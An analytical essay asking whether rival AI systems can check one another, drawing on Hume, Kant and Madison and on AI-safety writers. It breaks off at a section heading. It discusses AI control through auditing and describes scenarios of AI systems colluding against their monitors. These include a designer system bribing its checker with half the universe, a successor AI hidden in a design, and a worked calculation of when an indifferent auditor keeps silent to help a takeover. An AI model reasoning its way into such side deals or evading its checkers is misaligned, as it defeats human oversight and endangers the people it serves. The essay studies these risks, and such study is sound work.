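# Do rival AI systems check one another only if each is partly aligned?

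## The question, and what constitutional checks assumed about people

Rival checking is an arrangement in which AI systems with differing aims watch, expose or block one another, so that none can act against people unopposed. The idea responds to the difficulty of knowing what an AI system's aims are. Developers train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and it may end up with aims they never intended. Researchers call a system aligned to the extent that its aims match those of the people it serves. They cannot reliably confirm the match, because a system that only appears to behave well can look the same from outside as one that does. Confirming it becomes harder as AI systems take on work that no person has the time or skill to check. Another AI system could check that work, but researchers cannot reliably confirm that system's aims either.

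The people who wrote constitutions in the eighteenth century could not vouch for the character of future presidents and judges, so they gave rival offices the means and the motive to obstruct one another. Some people now hope to handle a similar uncertainty about AI systems by having rival systems check one another.

Suppose a city runs its water supply with two AI systems from different companies. One plans the treatment and repairs and the other audits the plans, and each month they swap jobs. The city's engineers read the summaries but cannot work through the plans themselves. In March the auditor finds that the planner has put off replacing a corroded main to spend the money on computing capacity for itself. If the auditor reports this, the city replaces the main. If it keeps quiet, the other system may overlook similar misuse in April, when it is the auditor.

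The auditor might report a fault because it cares somewhat about the people who drink the water, because the city rewards it for every fault it finds, or because it wants the planner's budget. Only the first reason involves any good will towards people, and the question is whether the arrangement can work without that good will.

Care is the weight a system gives to people's welfare for its own sake, rather than to obey a rule or seek a reward. An indifferent AI, which some writers call thoroughly misaligned, gives no weight to people's welfare except as a means to its own ends. An indifferent planner does not hate people, and it will keep the water clean for as long as clean water earns it something. A partly aligned AI gives some weight to human welfare or human authority, but also has aims people do not share. Human leverage is what people can still give, withhold or switch off, so that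 an AI system gains or loses by how it treats them. In the city, this leverage consists of the auditor's reward, the two contracts and the off switch.

A side deal, or collusion, is a spoken or tacit agreement among AI systems to stop checking one another and share the gains at people's expense. If one system stayed silent in March in return for the other's silence in April, that would be a side deal even if they never exchanged a message about it. In a constant-sum conflict, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no deal can benefit both. Two systems fighting over a fixed budget, with no other interests, would be in such a conflict and would have nothing to trade. Once they can also take something from the city, a trade can benefit both, which is why the case against relying on indifferent systems depends on side deals.

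### What "partly aligned" and "works" can mean

People who say that the rivals must be partly aligned may mean quite different things. The simplest condition is that every system cares a little. The planner and the auditor would both give the residents some weight, though each would also want a bigger budget. A looser condition is that at least one system cares. That system alone must then notice the corroded main and persuade the engineers, while its rival argues the opposite.

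It is also possible that neither system's preferences match the residents', but that some weighted sum of the two systems' preferences comes close, a condition called market alignment. For example, one system might spend too little on pipes and the other too much. Or each system may follow a rule, such as never stating a falsehood, without caring about the consequences. An honest but indifferent auditor would tell an engineer the truth about the main if asked, but would have no reason to bring it up otherwise.

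The answer depends a good deal on which of these one means. If one caring system is enough, it is false that *each* must be partly aligned. If honesty is enough, no system needs to care, but someone must first instil that honesty, and a system that reliably keeps a rule people gave it is already somewhat better than the worst case.

"Works" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that people survive, and nobody in the city dies of bad water. It may mean that people keep authority, so that the council can still overrule or replace both systems next year. Or it may mean only that people get sound advice, and the engineers learn the true state of the main. Any one of these can easily hold without the others. The two systems could give excellent advice about pipes for a decade while making themselves impossible to remove. The council could keep full legal power over both and have no idea which to believe.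 People could survive, even comfortably, in a city where their decisions made no difference. An argument that rivals will leave people alive therefore does not establish that people will stay in charge.

### Knaves and devils

The dispute over whether checks need good people is much older than computers. David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave", with "no other end, in all his actions, than private interest". On this view, people who rely on their rulers' good will have no security. Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, later took the maxim from Hume.

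Hume did not think most people were knaves. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and offered two explanations. First, people behave worse in groups than alone, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else's. Second, if self-interest sways only the majority of a senate, the whole senate acts as though it had no public-spirited member. The second explanation bears on whether one caring AI system might be enough, since a lone caring member changes nothing in a body that decides by majority. In an audit, that member can at least raise the alarm, and the outcome then depends on whether anyone able to act believes it.

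Hume concluded from the maxim that any divided government should be judged by whether the division of power makes each body's separate interest "concur with public". Where it does not, he expected "faction, disorder, and tyranny". Rivalry alone would not meet this standard, because two bodies' interests can conflict with each other and also with the public's.

In Hume's own example, the House of Commons had sole control over grants of money, and it could have stripped the crown of its powers one after another by attaching conditions to each grant. Nothing outside the Commons could stop it. By the maxim, it should have taken over the rest of the constitution, but it had not. Hume argued that the crown had offices to give away, which gave individual members a private reason to hold back. With those offices, and "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", the crown could win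 enough votes to keep the old constitution safe. He admitted that critics might call this influence corruption. His account of why the balance held therefore relied on both patronage and some members who were not knaves. He did not say whether patronage would have been enough without them.

Immanuel Kant made a stronger claim in *Towards Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that the problem of establishing a state "can be solved even for a nation of devils (if only they possess understanding)", as quoted in Gehad Marcon Bark's *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* (2025). He was answering the many who had argued that a republic would need a population of angels. Each devil wants general laws because he needs them to stay alive, but is secretly inclined to exempt himself. The task is to set up the state so that these inclinations check one another and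 the devils behave in public as if they had no ill will. Nobody has to become a better person first, and Kant thought that good morals among a people follow from a good constitution rather than precede it.

William Clohesy, whose 1995 interpretation Bark examines, took Kant to mean that a constitution can work for devils but that devils cannot write it themselves. On this reading, a wise and patient lawgiver supplies the laws from outside, and the devils obey because obedience suits them better than civil war. Bark objects that this lawgiver would need to be nearly omniscient. For a creature that obeys only from calculation, "the slightest prospect of impunity" makes breaking the law the better choice, and one unpunished breach may set off others until the state falls apart. Bark directs the objection at Clohesy's version of the devils, who can reason about means but cannot choose their own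 ends, but it seems to apply to any agent that obeys only because obedience serves its goals.

For AI, people would take the lawgiver's place and would have to catch nearly every breach by systems that may be better at concealment than they are. Rival checking tries to close that gap by having the devils police one another, which brings back the auditor's problem in March.

Another difference may matter more. Kant's devils accept the law because each is in danger from the others, so everyone the law protects is someone whose restraint the others need. AI systems might likewise have good reasons to agree on laws that protect them from one another, but the argument about devils gives them no reason to extend those laws to a weaker party whose restraint they do not need.

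### Madison on ambition and virtue

James Madison seems at first to agree with Kant. *The Federalist 51* appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788, while the American states were deciding whether to ratify the new federal constitution. It was signed "Publius", a pen name Madison shared with Hamilton and John Jay. Madison and Hamilton both later claimed the essay, but its modern editors attribute it to Madison on internal evidence. Publius asked how to keep the branches of a government in their proper places when written limits had proved inadequate. He proposed giving the officials in each branch both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment or pay. Publius described the general policy as "supplying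 by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

A week later, *The Federalist 55*, which historians usually credit to Madison as well, took a more hopeful view of people than that plan suggests. It considered whether a House of Representatives with only sixty-five members would be safe. Publius wrote that people are depraved enough to call for some distrust but also have qualities that justify some confidence, and that a republic has to rely on those qualities "in a higher degree than any other form" of government. If people were as bad as the constitution's opponents claimed, he argued, only despotism could stop them "from destroying and devouring one another".

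Madison was blunter in his speech of 20 June 1788 to the Virginia ratifying convention. During a debate on the federal courts, he complained that his opponents assumed Congress would do every mischief it could. He refused to assume either that its members would show "the most exalted integrity and sublime virtue". But if there were no virtue among the people, he said, "No theoretical checks—no form of Government, can render us secure." He called it "a chimerical idea" to expect liberty from any form of government without that virtue.

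Madison could hold both views because he expected different things of officials and voters. He relied on rival ambition to check officials, whose virtue he did not want to depend on, but he needed voters with enough virtue and intelligence to choose decent officials. In Virginia he said outright that he placed his confidence in the people who choose the rulers, not in the rulers. In his earlier essay on ambition, he had called dependence on the people "the primary controul on the government" and counted the contest between the branches among the "auxiliary precautions" that experience had shown were also necessary.

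This reconciliation is imperfect. In *Federalist 55* Madison doubted that voters, then or in the years just ahead, would elect sixty-five or a hundred men who would "either desire or dare" to betray them within two years, though he declined to predict the more distant future. "Dare" refers to fear of the consequences, but "desire" refers to character, so his confidence rested partly on the officials' own character and on voters to select for it.

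The same essay considered whether the president might buy the loyalty of Congress with appointments. Madison thought such a "mercenary and perfidious combination" improbable, since the branches stood on different foundations and all answered to the public. The constitution also barred members of Congress from taking any civil office that had been created, or whose pay had gone up, during their term. This left the president with little to offer them, so the design did not rely only on the hope that the branches would not collude.

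Madison also rejected the idea of a guardian that stands above the contending parties and answers to none of them, a remedy that designers of AI systems may find tempting. *Federalist 51* calls such a guardian in government, a hereditary or self-appointed authority, "a precarious security", because a power independent of society may side with an unjust majority as easily as with the minority, and may turn against both. He preferred to have so many separate interests that an unjust majority could seldom form.

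### What the governed can withhold

All of this assumed that the governed were strong. *Federalist 51* describes a government "administered by men over men", whose officials need votes, taxes and a good name. In Virginia, Madison argued that judges would not abuse their power, because doing so would rouse the indignation of the whole people. Hume stated the assumption most generally in *Of the First Principles of Government*, writing that "Force is always on the side of the governed" and that rulers, even despots, therefore have only opinion to support them. A ruler who loses that support faces a population that could overpower him.

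Madison argued that the strong have a selfish reason to protect the weak. Without law, even the stronger individuals are uncertain of their position, so they submit to a government that protects everybody. This argument depends on the strong expecting that they may be weak one day. An AI system could well expect a newer system to overtake it, and might want rules that protect outdated AI systems. It is much less clear that it would ever expect to be in a human's position.

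In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume considered what happens when the weaker party has no force at all. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so inferior in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, because justice arises only among parties with some degree of equality. The creatures would keep their possessions only by permission, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what people did to them. Hume had mainly animals in mind. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Ivana Zagorac, 2015) quotes this passage and cites the political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that human beings could themselves be the weaker party if they met a species with more advanced technology.

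She asks how much protection kindness would give, and concludes that it would not be enough. Humanity in Hume's sense, the disinterested preference for the well-being of others, "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can sympathise with any creature that suffers, but in practice they help the few who are close to them. Her argument is about human psychology as Hume described it, and an artificial system's care might work differently. Still, it is a reason to ask whether any AI system that cares a little about others would act on that care when doing so required a sacrifice.

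### Checks and balances for AI

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among the four. This report concerns checks between rival AI systems rather than between AI and human institutions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early statement of this idea in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes.

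Karnofsky borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell which of the applicants are schemers. Karnofsky suggested having the candidates evaluate one another, so that the child only has to verify basic facts. Similarly, AI systems might criticise each other's plans, inspect each other's internal workings and carry out random audits, and human interests might prevail even if no single system was safe by itself.

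In this proposal, the auditor does its job because it is rewarded differently from the system it audits. Training might reward one system for answers that people rate highly, and the auditor for convincing arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky worked this through for software vulnerabilities. A system with unintended aims might keep a security hole secret to use later. If training rewards it only for finding and patching holes, it loses reward by doing so. If several such systems compete, and each has to find something the others missed, secrecy is even less worthwhile, since another system may report the hole first. This is Madison's device of tying the officeholder's interest to the office, with reward in training in place of salary and ambition.

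Karnofsky named two ways it could fail. First, the systems might coordinate against people, for instance if even the auditors could best pursue their unintended aims by leaving the worst problems unreported. He proposed to make this harder by using systems that differ a good deal from one another, including some with deliberately limited abilities. Second, the argument between the systems might become too hard for people to referee. Karnofsky called it "genuinely uncertain" whether a child could work out who is right when one adult accuses another of deceiving the child. Madison made the same point in Virginia, that the checks presuppose someone outside them with enough intelligence to choose. Karnofsky also set a demanding standard for success, since he counted humanity as defeated even if AI systems took control of the world and kept people out of the way without killing anyone.

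How much the systems care about people and how much leverage people still have over them will matter in every case of rival checking. Karnofsky's proposal relies very little on the systems caring about people but heavily on human leverage, because people must still run the training, hand out the rewards and act on what the auditors report.

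## Two AI systems that care nothing for people

Karnofsky worried that auditing systems might coordinate with the systems they audit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks sufficiently intelligent systems probably would. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect catastrophe, two of which concern rival systems.

In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences, systems far more capable than any person, which have different aims and share the world with humanity. He says the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the twenty to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Parties who do not trust each other can still make an agreement if each can work out what the others will do. He thinks superintelligences could do this by reasoning about one another's code. People cannot reason reliably about that code, so they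 could not take part.

Point 35 describes a side deal between a system and its checker. One AI system designs nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery, and secretly wants only staples. People have set another AI system to check the designs, and it secretly wants only paperclips. Writers in this field use pointless goals like these to stand for any aim that leaves people out. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. It does not need to know what the checker wants, because half the universe will serve almost any goal. The checker only has to verify that the commitment is real. Yudkowsky adds that human-level intelligences could not do this, so the example applies only to systems above that level. In a cruder version, the designer hides a new superintelligence inside the design, built to divide the universe between the two systems.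 A superhuman checker would recognize its purpose even though people would not.

Later that year Yudkowsky defended the argument in an online exchange with Eric Drexler, an engineer who had proposed dividing work among many different systems to make collusion difficult. Drexler wanted something like a theorem before anyone dismissed such proposals. Yudkowsky replied that there would be no proof, since some possible set of twenty superintelligences must include one that betrays the others. He was asking which systems developers could actually produce with current training methods. He could believe that developers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but he doubted that people could do enough with those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. That is a considerable concession, because it leaves open whether rivals could check each other while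 they remain weak.

In the same exchange he explained why differing aims would not stop the systems from cooperating. Each only has to get more from an agreement than it would get without one, so they need no common goal or loyalty to one another. He also thought that people who could verify an AI system's intentions well enough to join such an agreement would not need rival systems, because they could bargain with a single system or build one they knew would cooperate.

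Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since made the case without any reasoning about code. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children. The children also own a chest of treasure and reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this arrangement to last only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

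They think the temptation to collude would be greatest if people used rival systems to work out how to align AI, because success would end every misaligned system's chance of taking over later. They compare this to asking the sociopaths to perform a ritual that makes the children rulers forever, and they expect the sociopaths to look hardest for a way to collude when the ritual is almost complete. They also doubt that people could find suitable monitors, which would have to be clever enough to see through the other system's tricks but limited enough that nobody has to worry about the monitors themselves.

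### Why the weak get left out

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) gives a more everyday reason to expect side deals. Ruthenis first goes through the usual theory. Good reasoners tend to converge on the same methods, so a superintelligence could predict what another would decide by examining its own reasoning, and the two could conspire without communicating. He compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the same alibi when questioned separately. They bear a third suspect no ill will, but they know him less well and could not guess what he would say, so he tells a different story and looks like the liar.

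Ruthenis finds this theory plausible but unnecessary. He thinks it is enough that the strong can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. In his example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other and makes one of them a sensible offer. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two powers meet several times and bargain over other matters. Each time, hints about the tribe's offer slip out as each power looks for an advantage. Once the other power knows of the offer, it can make a better one. The tribe is not there to reply and could not match the new terms if it were.

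The size of the stakes makes this worse. Ruthenis imagines people offering an AI system two more paperclips for a good day's work. The system wants the paperclips, but it is also discussing how to divide the galaxy, and another AI system can offer it a star for keeping quiet.

His account assumes that powerful systems can communicate whenever they like. In the city where two AI systems run the water, engineers decide, at least at first, what the planner and the auditor may send each other. A commenter under Ruthenis's essay objected that engineers do not build software services as he imagines. A system might check a treatment plan for a hospital patient, lose all memory of it, and a moment later check the structure of a building. It would have no information about who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and no spare computing time in which to negotiate. The commenter claimed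 only that this would make collusion much harder. Ruthenis, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect that capable systems could pass each other messages people would not notice. Even without such messages, the restrictions would have to survive commercial pressure, because a system that retains last month's plans is more useful to a city than one that does not.

### What silence is worth

A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

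Suppose the auditor in the water system is indifferent to the residents, and the planner offers it a side deal to take over from the people who run the city. Let 1 stand for everything the two systems could gain by taking over. If the deal fails, people switch the auditor off and it gets nothing. The deal is therefore worth q × p × s to the auditor, where q is the probability that the planner keeps its side of the deal, p is the probability that the takeover succeeds if both systems keep to the deal, and s is the auditor's share of the gains. If the auditor reports the planner instead, it earns a reward r.

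If q = 0.9, p = 0.6, s = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, which is 27 times the reward for reporting, so the auditor keeps quiet. But suppose people have good security, off switches that work and other ways to get clean water, so that a takeover has only a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01). The deal is then worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045, less than half the reward, so the auditor reports the planner.

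| Situation | q | p | s | Value of the deal | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems, people have little leverage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Two systems, people have great leverage | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0045 | 0.01 |
| Twenty systems that decide independently, little leverage | 0.135 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Twenty systems that reason alike, little leverage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.01 |

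The auditor cares about no one in either row, and it reports the planner in the second for the same selfish reason that it kept quiet in the first. Indifferent rivals can therefore check each other while human leverage is high, so in that situation neither system has to be partly aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares's own analogy allows for this, since the children's rewards work as long as the children can keep hold of the chest.

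With these numbers, the auditor switches from reporting to silence when the takeover's chance of success reaches r ÷ (q × s), or about 2.2 per cent. The change could be abrupt because the planner makes the same calculation. When a takeover looks hopeless, the planner would also rather report than keep a deal, so the auditor's trust in it should be much lower than 0.9. When a takeover looks promising, each has more reason to trust the other, which makes the deal more attractive to both. People would see honest reports until the switch. Ten years of such reports would show that reporting had served the auditor better than silence over that period, but would give little idea of what it would do once people became easier to overpower.

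The formula leaves out a further reason for an indifferent system to behave well early on. If it reports a partner today, it collects the reward and may get another chance at a takeover when the odds are better. Yudkowsky and Soares's ritual removes that later opportunity, and a system that expects to lose its last chance may accept worse odds.

People could also try to raise the reward. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the auditor would go on reporting until a takeover had about a 22 per cent chance. But the auditor has to believe it will be paid and be able to keep what it receives. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes such promises hard to rely on. They describe people and AI systems as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be costly.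 They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the two sides can build a history of small, profitable exchanges. That would give an AI system more to lose by turning on people. It would also give resources to systems that might use them in a takeover, so r and p could rise together.

Any reward people offer may look small to a system with unlimited ambitions. If the auditor values every additional galaxy as much as the last, a well-paid job in a water department is worth almost nothing to it compared with half the universe, and even a tiny chance of success would tempt it. A system that would be nearly satisfied with a modest amount is much easier to buy off. Neither system cares about people, so indifference alone does not determine how a system will respond to a given reward.

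Adding more systems can help, but only if they decide independently. In the exchange with Drexler, a commenter pointed out that people would stop using any system they caught deceiving them. If one of twenty told the truth, the others would lose everything. Suppose all twenty must stay silent, and each of the auditor's nineteen partners does so with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all nineteen stay silent is 0.9^19, or about 0.135. Each system would also get only a twentieth of the gains. The deal is then worth about 0.004, and the auditor does better to report even though people have little leverage. But if the twenty reason so similarly that they all keep the deal or all break it, the chance is 0.9 again and the deal is worth 0.027, so the auditor does better to stay silent. Yudkowsky's point 34 depends on superintelligences predicting one another well enough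 to coordinate like this. Among less capable systems, the most worrying case is probably twenty copies of one model.

### Rivals for the whole universe

One objection is that indifferent systems would have nothing to trade. Suppose one wants to turn the universe into staples and the other into paperclips. Any star made into staples can't be made into paperclips, so the two appear to be in a constant-sum conflict. A critic of Yudkowsky argued this in the exchange under Drexler's proposal, adding that any alliance between such systems would last only until one could overpower the other.

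Another participant answered with a table of outcomes. The figures give the value of each outcome to each system.

| Outcome | Value to system 1 | Value to system 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets the universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two systems have a common interest because people may switch both of them off. The total is 0 in that outcome and 1 in each of the first two, and if those two were the only outcomes, the systems would have nothing to bargain over. If they cooperate against people and then toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected value of 0.5. If they refuse to cooperate and people switch them both off, each gets 0. A system that wants only paperclips would prefer even a one per cent chance of getting the universe to no chance, even if its partner had the other 99 per cent.

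For the conflict to be constant-sum, a universe of staples would have to be as bad for system 1 as a universe of paperclips is good. System 1 would value winning at 1, losing at −1 and the outcome in which neither wins at 0. A coin toss for the universe would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as if people switched both systems off, so system 1 would gain nothing from a deal. Yudkowsky accepted that exact opposites might well betray each other, but he doubted that anyone could build them, since developers would need far more control over a system's aims than they have. His critic replied that it is easy to reverse a goal mathematically, for instance by telling one system to produce as many paperclips as possible and another to produce as few as possible. Training a system to adopt such a goal and no other is much harder. Developers who could do so reliably might also be able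 to give a single system aims that people would welcome.

Giving the two systems opposing rewards would not make their interests completely opposed. Even if the city made the auditor's reward rise by exactly as much as the planner's fell, both systems would still lose if the city replaced them.

The critic's better answer was to question the third row. He thought that somebody always wins in the long run, so if neither system gets the universe, people must. That makes people a third player. If AI systems are as foreign to each other as they are to people, one of them is as likely to join people against its rival as to join the rival against people.

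People would need something to offer in that alliance, though. If they can still switch off both systems, they are valuable allies, and the calculation above already favours reporting. If they no longer can, their help is useful to an AI system only when it is so evenly matched with its rival that a little help could decide the contest, even from people who could defeat neither system on their own. They would still have to rely on the winner to keep its promises once it no longer needed their help.

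### Partners who may attack later

Indifferent systems have the same problem with each other. If the planner cares only about staples, the auditor has to expect it to break their agreement as soon as doing so would get it more staples. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, uses bargaining theory to make this point in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi names two obstacles that stop even perfectly rational parties from reaching agreement. The first is private information, because a system may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing the secrets that make it strong. The second is commitment, because a system that promises today to share the gains cannot easily bind itself to do so after it has become stronger.

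In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two systems could also jointly oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent them. Ruthenis similarly proposes that AI systems build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, and that they all hand their resources over to it. People could not join such an agreement, because they could not tell whether the successor would honour their share or cheat them.

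Assadi doubts that any of this would work perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so exchanging copies would not reveal everything about their intentions. One party might hide a weakness in the system they build together, and a less skilled party might not notice. These objections seem fair for systems that are not much better than people at understanding AI. To build a successor that reliably has the agreed values, the systems would have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences would have done so. There could well be a period when AI systems could take over but could not yet verify each other's promises. Systems that care nothing for people would be most likely to check one another during that period.

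Even in that period, distrust has to be very strong to prevent a side deal. If a takeover has a probability of success of p = 0.6 and each system gets half the gains, the auditor prefers the deal as long as it thinks the planner has at least about a one in thirty chance of keeping it. The systems need to trust each other only until they have disposed of people, so the deal doesn't have to lead to lasting peace. Even if both know they will then fight a war that each has an even chance of winning and that will destroy four-fifths of everything they took, the auditor's expected share falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054, still more than five times the reward for reporting.

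Distrust between the systems is more useful to people before the two have made a deal. The first system to propose a takeover gives the other something to report, and if the other reports it for a reward, the proposer loses everything. People therefore have a reason to keep systems uncertain about one another and to act quickly on any report.

AI systems that fail to agree can still endanger people. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) treats a catastrophic breakdown of bargaining between AI systems as an existential risk in itself, which aligning the systems would not be enough to remove. Two systems that cannot trust each other enough to conspire against a city may also be unable to avoid a war that destroys it.

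### Robbery as a precedent

The remaining objection is that indifferent AI systems would leave people's property alone to protect their own. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retired people have few skills to sell, and they need neighbours who obey the law but not neighbours who share their values. Hanson thought that if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live on what they already owned and have a "comfortable if not central" place in that world.

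Hanson did not explain in detail why powerful robots would keep applying the law to people, but Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, worked out a mechanism that does not require compassion. She understood law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. A robot that wants to rob people must persuade most of the group's powerful members to change sides at once. Everyone it approaches risks punishment merely for failing to report the plot, and a larger plot is easier to discover. Even if the robbery succeeds, the robbers then belong to a smaller group that has shown it will plunder a minority, and many of them may be in the next minority.

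Grace was less sure how much compassion contributes to the stability of existing law. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so the safety of the elderly is weak evidence for her mechanism. She suggested looking at groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but said she had not studied this closely. She also noted that a majority can take a lot from a minority while still appearing just.

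Assadi gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and could easily win any war that followed. He accepts that Americans care somewhat about Alaskans, but thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain, and industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Russia was also in a civil war after years of world war.

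In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Daniel Filan questioned whether AI systems would see themselves in people's position the way other Americans see themselves in Alaskans' position. He suggested that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, so any system that still did useful work would have little to fear. Assadi replied that a system that is useful today will one day be obsolete and, like people, will still own property but have nothing to offer. A system that expects this has reason to oppose the rule.

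This partly answers a doubt about Madison's argument, which is that an AI system might expect a newer system to overtake it but would hardly expect to be in a human's position. Assadi gives such a system a reason to expect something quite similar. Filan pointed out that the reply works only if AI systems keep improving by replacing one another. If existing systems can upgrade themselves indefinitely, they need never become obsolete. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too, and Filan thought an AI system would probably be much easier to upgrade, since engineers can record and alter its workings.

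Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison in their reply on the If Anyone Builds It site. They point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. People respect one another's property but not the property of hens or, in the past, dodos. AI systems could likewise keep every promise to each other while taking whatever they wanted from people. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey the mice. They do not claim to know when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the mice would not stay in charge.

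The hen is a good example because the line between hens and people is clear, so a farmer who takes eggs does not worry that he will be robbed next. Grace had identified this as the weak point of her own argument. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, the robbers can treat the robbery as a special case and expect one another to join in. She therefore hoped for a wide range of robots and of mixtures of robots and people, all under one law, so that nobody could say exactly where the line fell. Assadi similarly expects AI systems to enter the economy gradually, in organisations that also include people, and asks why all AI systems would form a coalition against all people instead of forming coalitions that include both.

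Sources also disagree about how much AI systems would need a general law. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the abstract of a lecture, traces the value of law to human limitations: people have limited memory and processing capacity, are partial, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations would have less reason to value law. Assadi answers that private information and broken commitments cause problems for rational agents too. If he is right, AI systems will continue to judge each other by past conduct, including conduct towards people. But if they can inspect one another's minds, they will have little need to infer anything from a robbery. That ability would therefore weaken the precedent argument, and it would also let indifferent systems trust each other in a side deal.

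The precedent argument also protects people best when they have little left to take. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two AI systems could rob people with certainty and split what they took evenly. If people own half of everything, each system begins with a quarter and ends with a half. The robbery is worthwhile unless each system expects at least a 50 per cent chance of losing everything later. If people own only one per cent, each system begins with 49.5 per cent and gains half a percentage point, so a one per cent chance of losing everything is enough to deter it.

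That is close to the retirement Hanson described. It could be pleasant, but the council would no longer run the city, and the retirement might not be secure. AI systems that controlled the legislature could raise land taxes, without breaking property law, until people could not afford to live anywhere.

Rival checking may itself weaken the protection of precedent. It separates AI systems, which watch each other and can be switched off, from the people who can switch them off. A system looking for a boundary at which the law might safely stop could easily find one in that division.

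## Weaker peoples between rival empires

From the seventeenth century to the twentieth, European empires distrusted one another, often went to war and gave little weight to the peoples whose land they wanted. Both sides of the AI argument have therefore used them as evidence of how indifferent rivals behave. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* includes colonisers from hostile nations, who coordinate to enslave native tribes, among its examples of the strong combining against the weak. A commenter under the essay disagreed, saying that the colonisers raced and fought each other for the world and cooperated very little, while native peoples picked one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The commenter did not claim that they generally had, but thought that the choice of ally had mattered, and that the Cherokee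 had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock.

The commenter is right about the fighting, at least in the Americas. *Colliding Cultures*, a chapter on the early colonies, counts seven European states with permanent settlements there by the end of the seventeenth century, and England had taken Jamaica from Spain by force. But in Africa, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming coasts, at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 with no African ruler present. Over the next thirty years they took most of the continent without going to war with one another over it.

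The commenter's own examples are also mixed. In 1670 the Susquehannock had a fort and controlled the fur trade in their river valley, but the Iroquois later subdued them. Virginia Places' *The Susquehannock in Virginia* describes fierce wars among native peoples who needed European guns, while the French, English and Dutch played one group against another. The strong can evidently use this tactic on the weak too. The Cherokee did keep a nation, but American soldiers drove most of them from their homeland in 1838, when it no longer bordered a rival empire.

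The Tlaxcala of central Mexico are a better example of a people who benefited from their choice of ally. They joined the Spanish against their old enemies, the Mexica. They still came under Spanish rule, but according to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an informal essay, they gained exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and somewhat better jobs than other groups the Spanish ruled.

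Scattered cases like these can support either side. Three longer episodes show more about why rival powers protected a weaker people or divided its land.

### The Haudenosaunee between Britain and France

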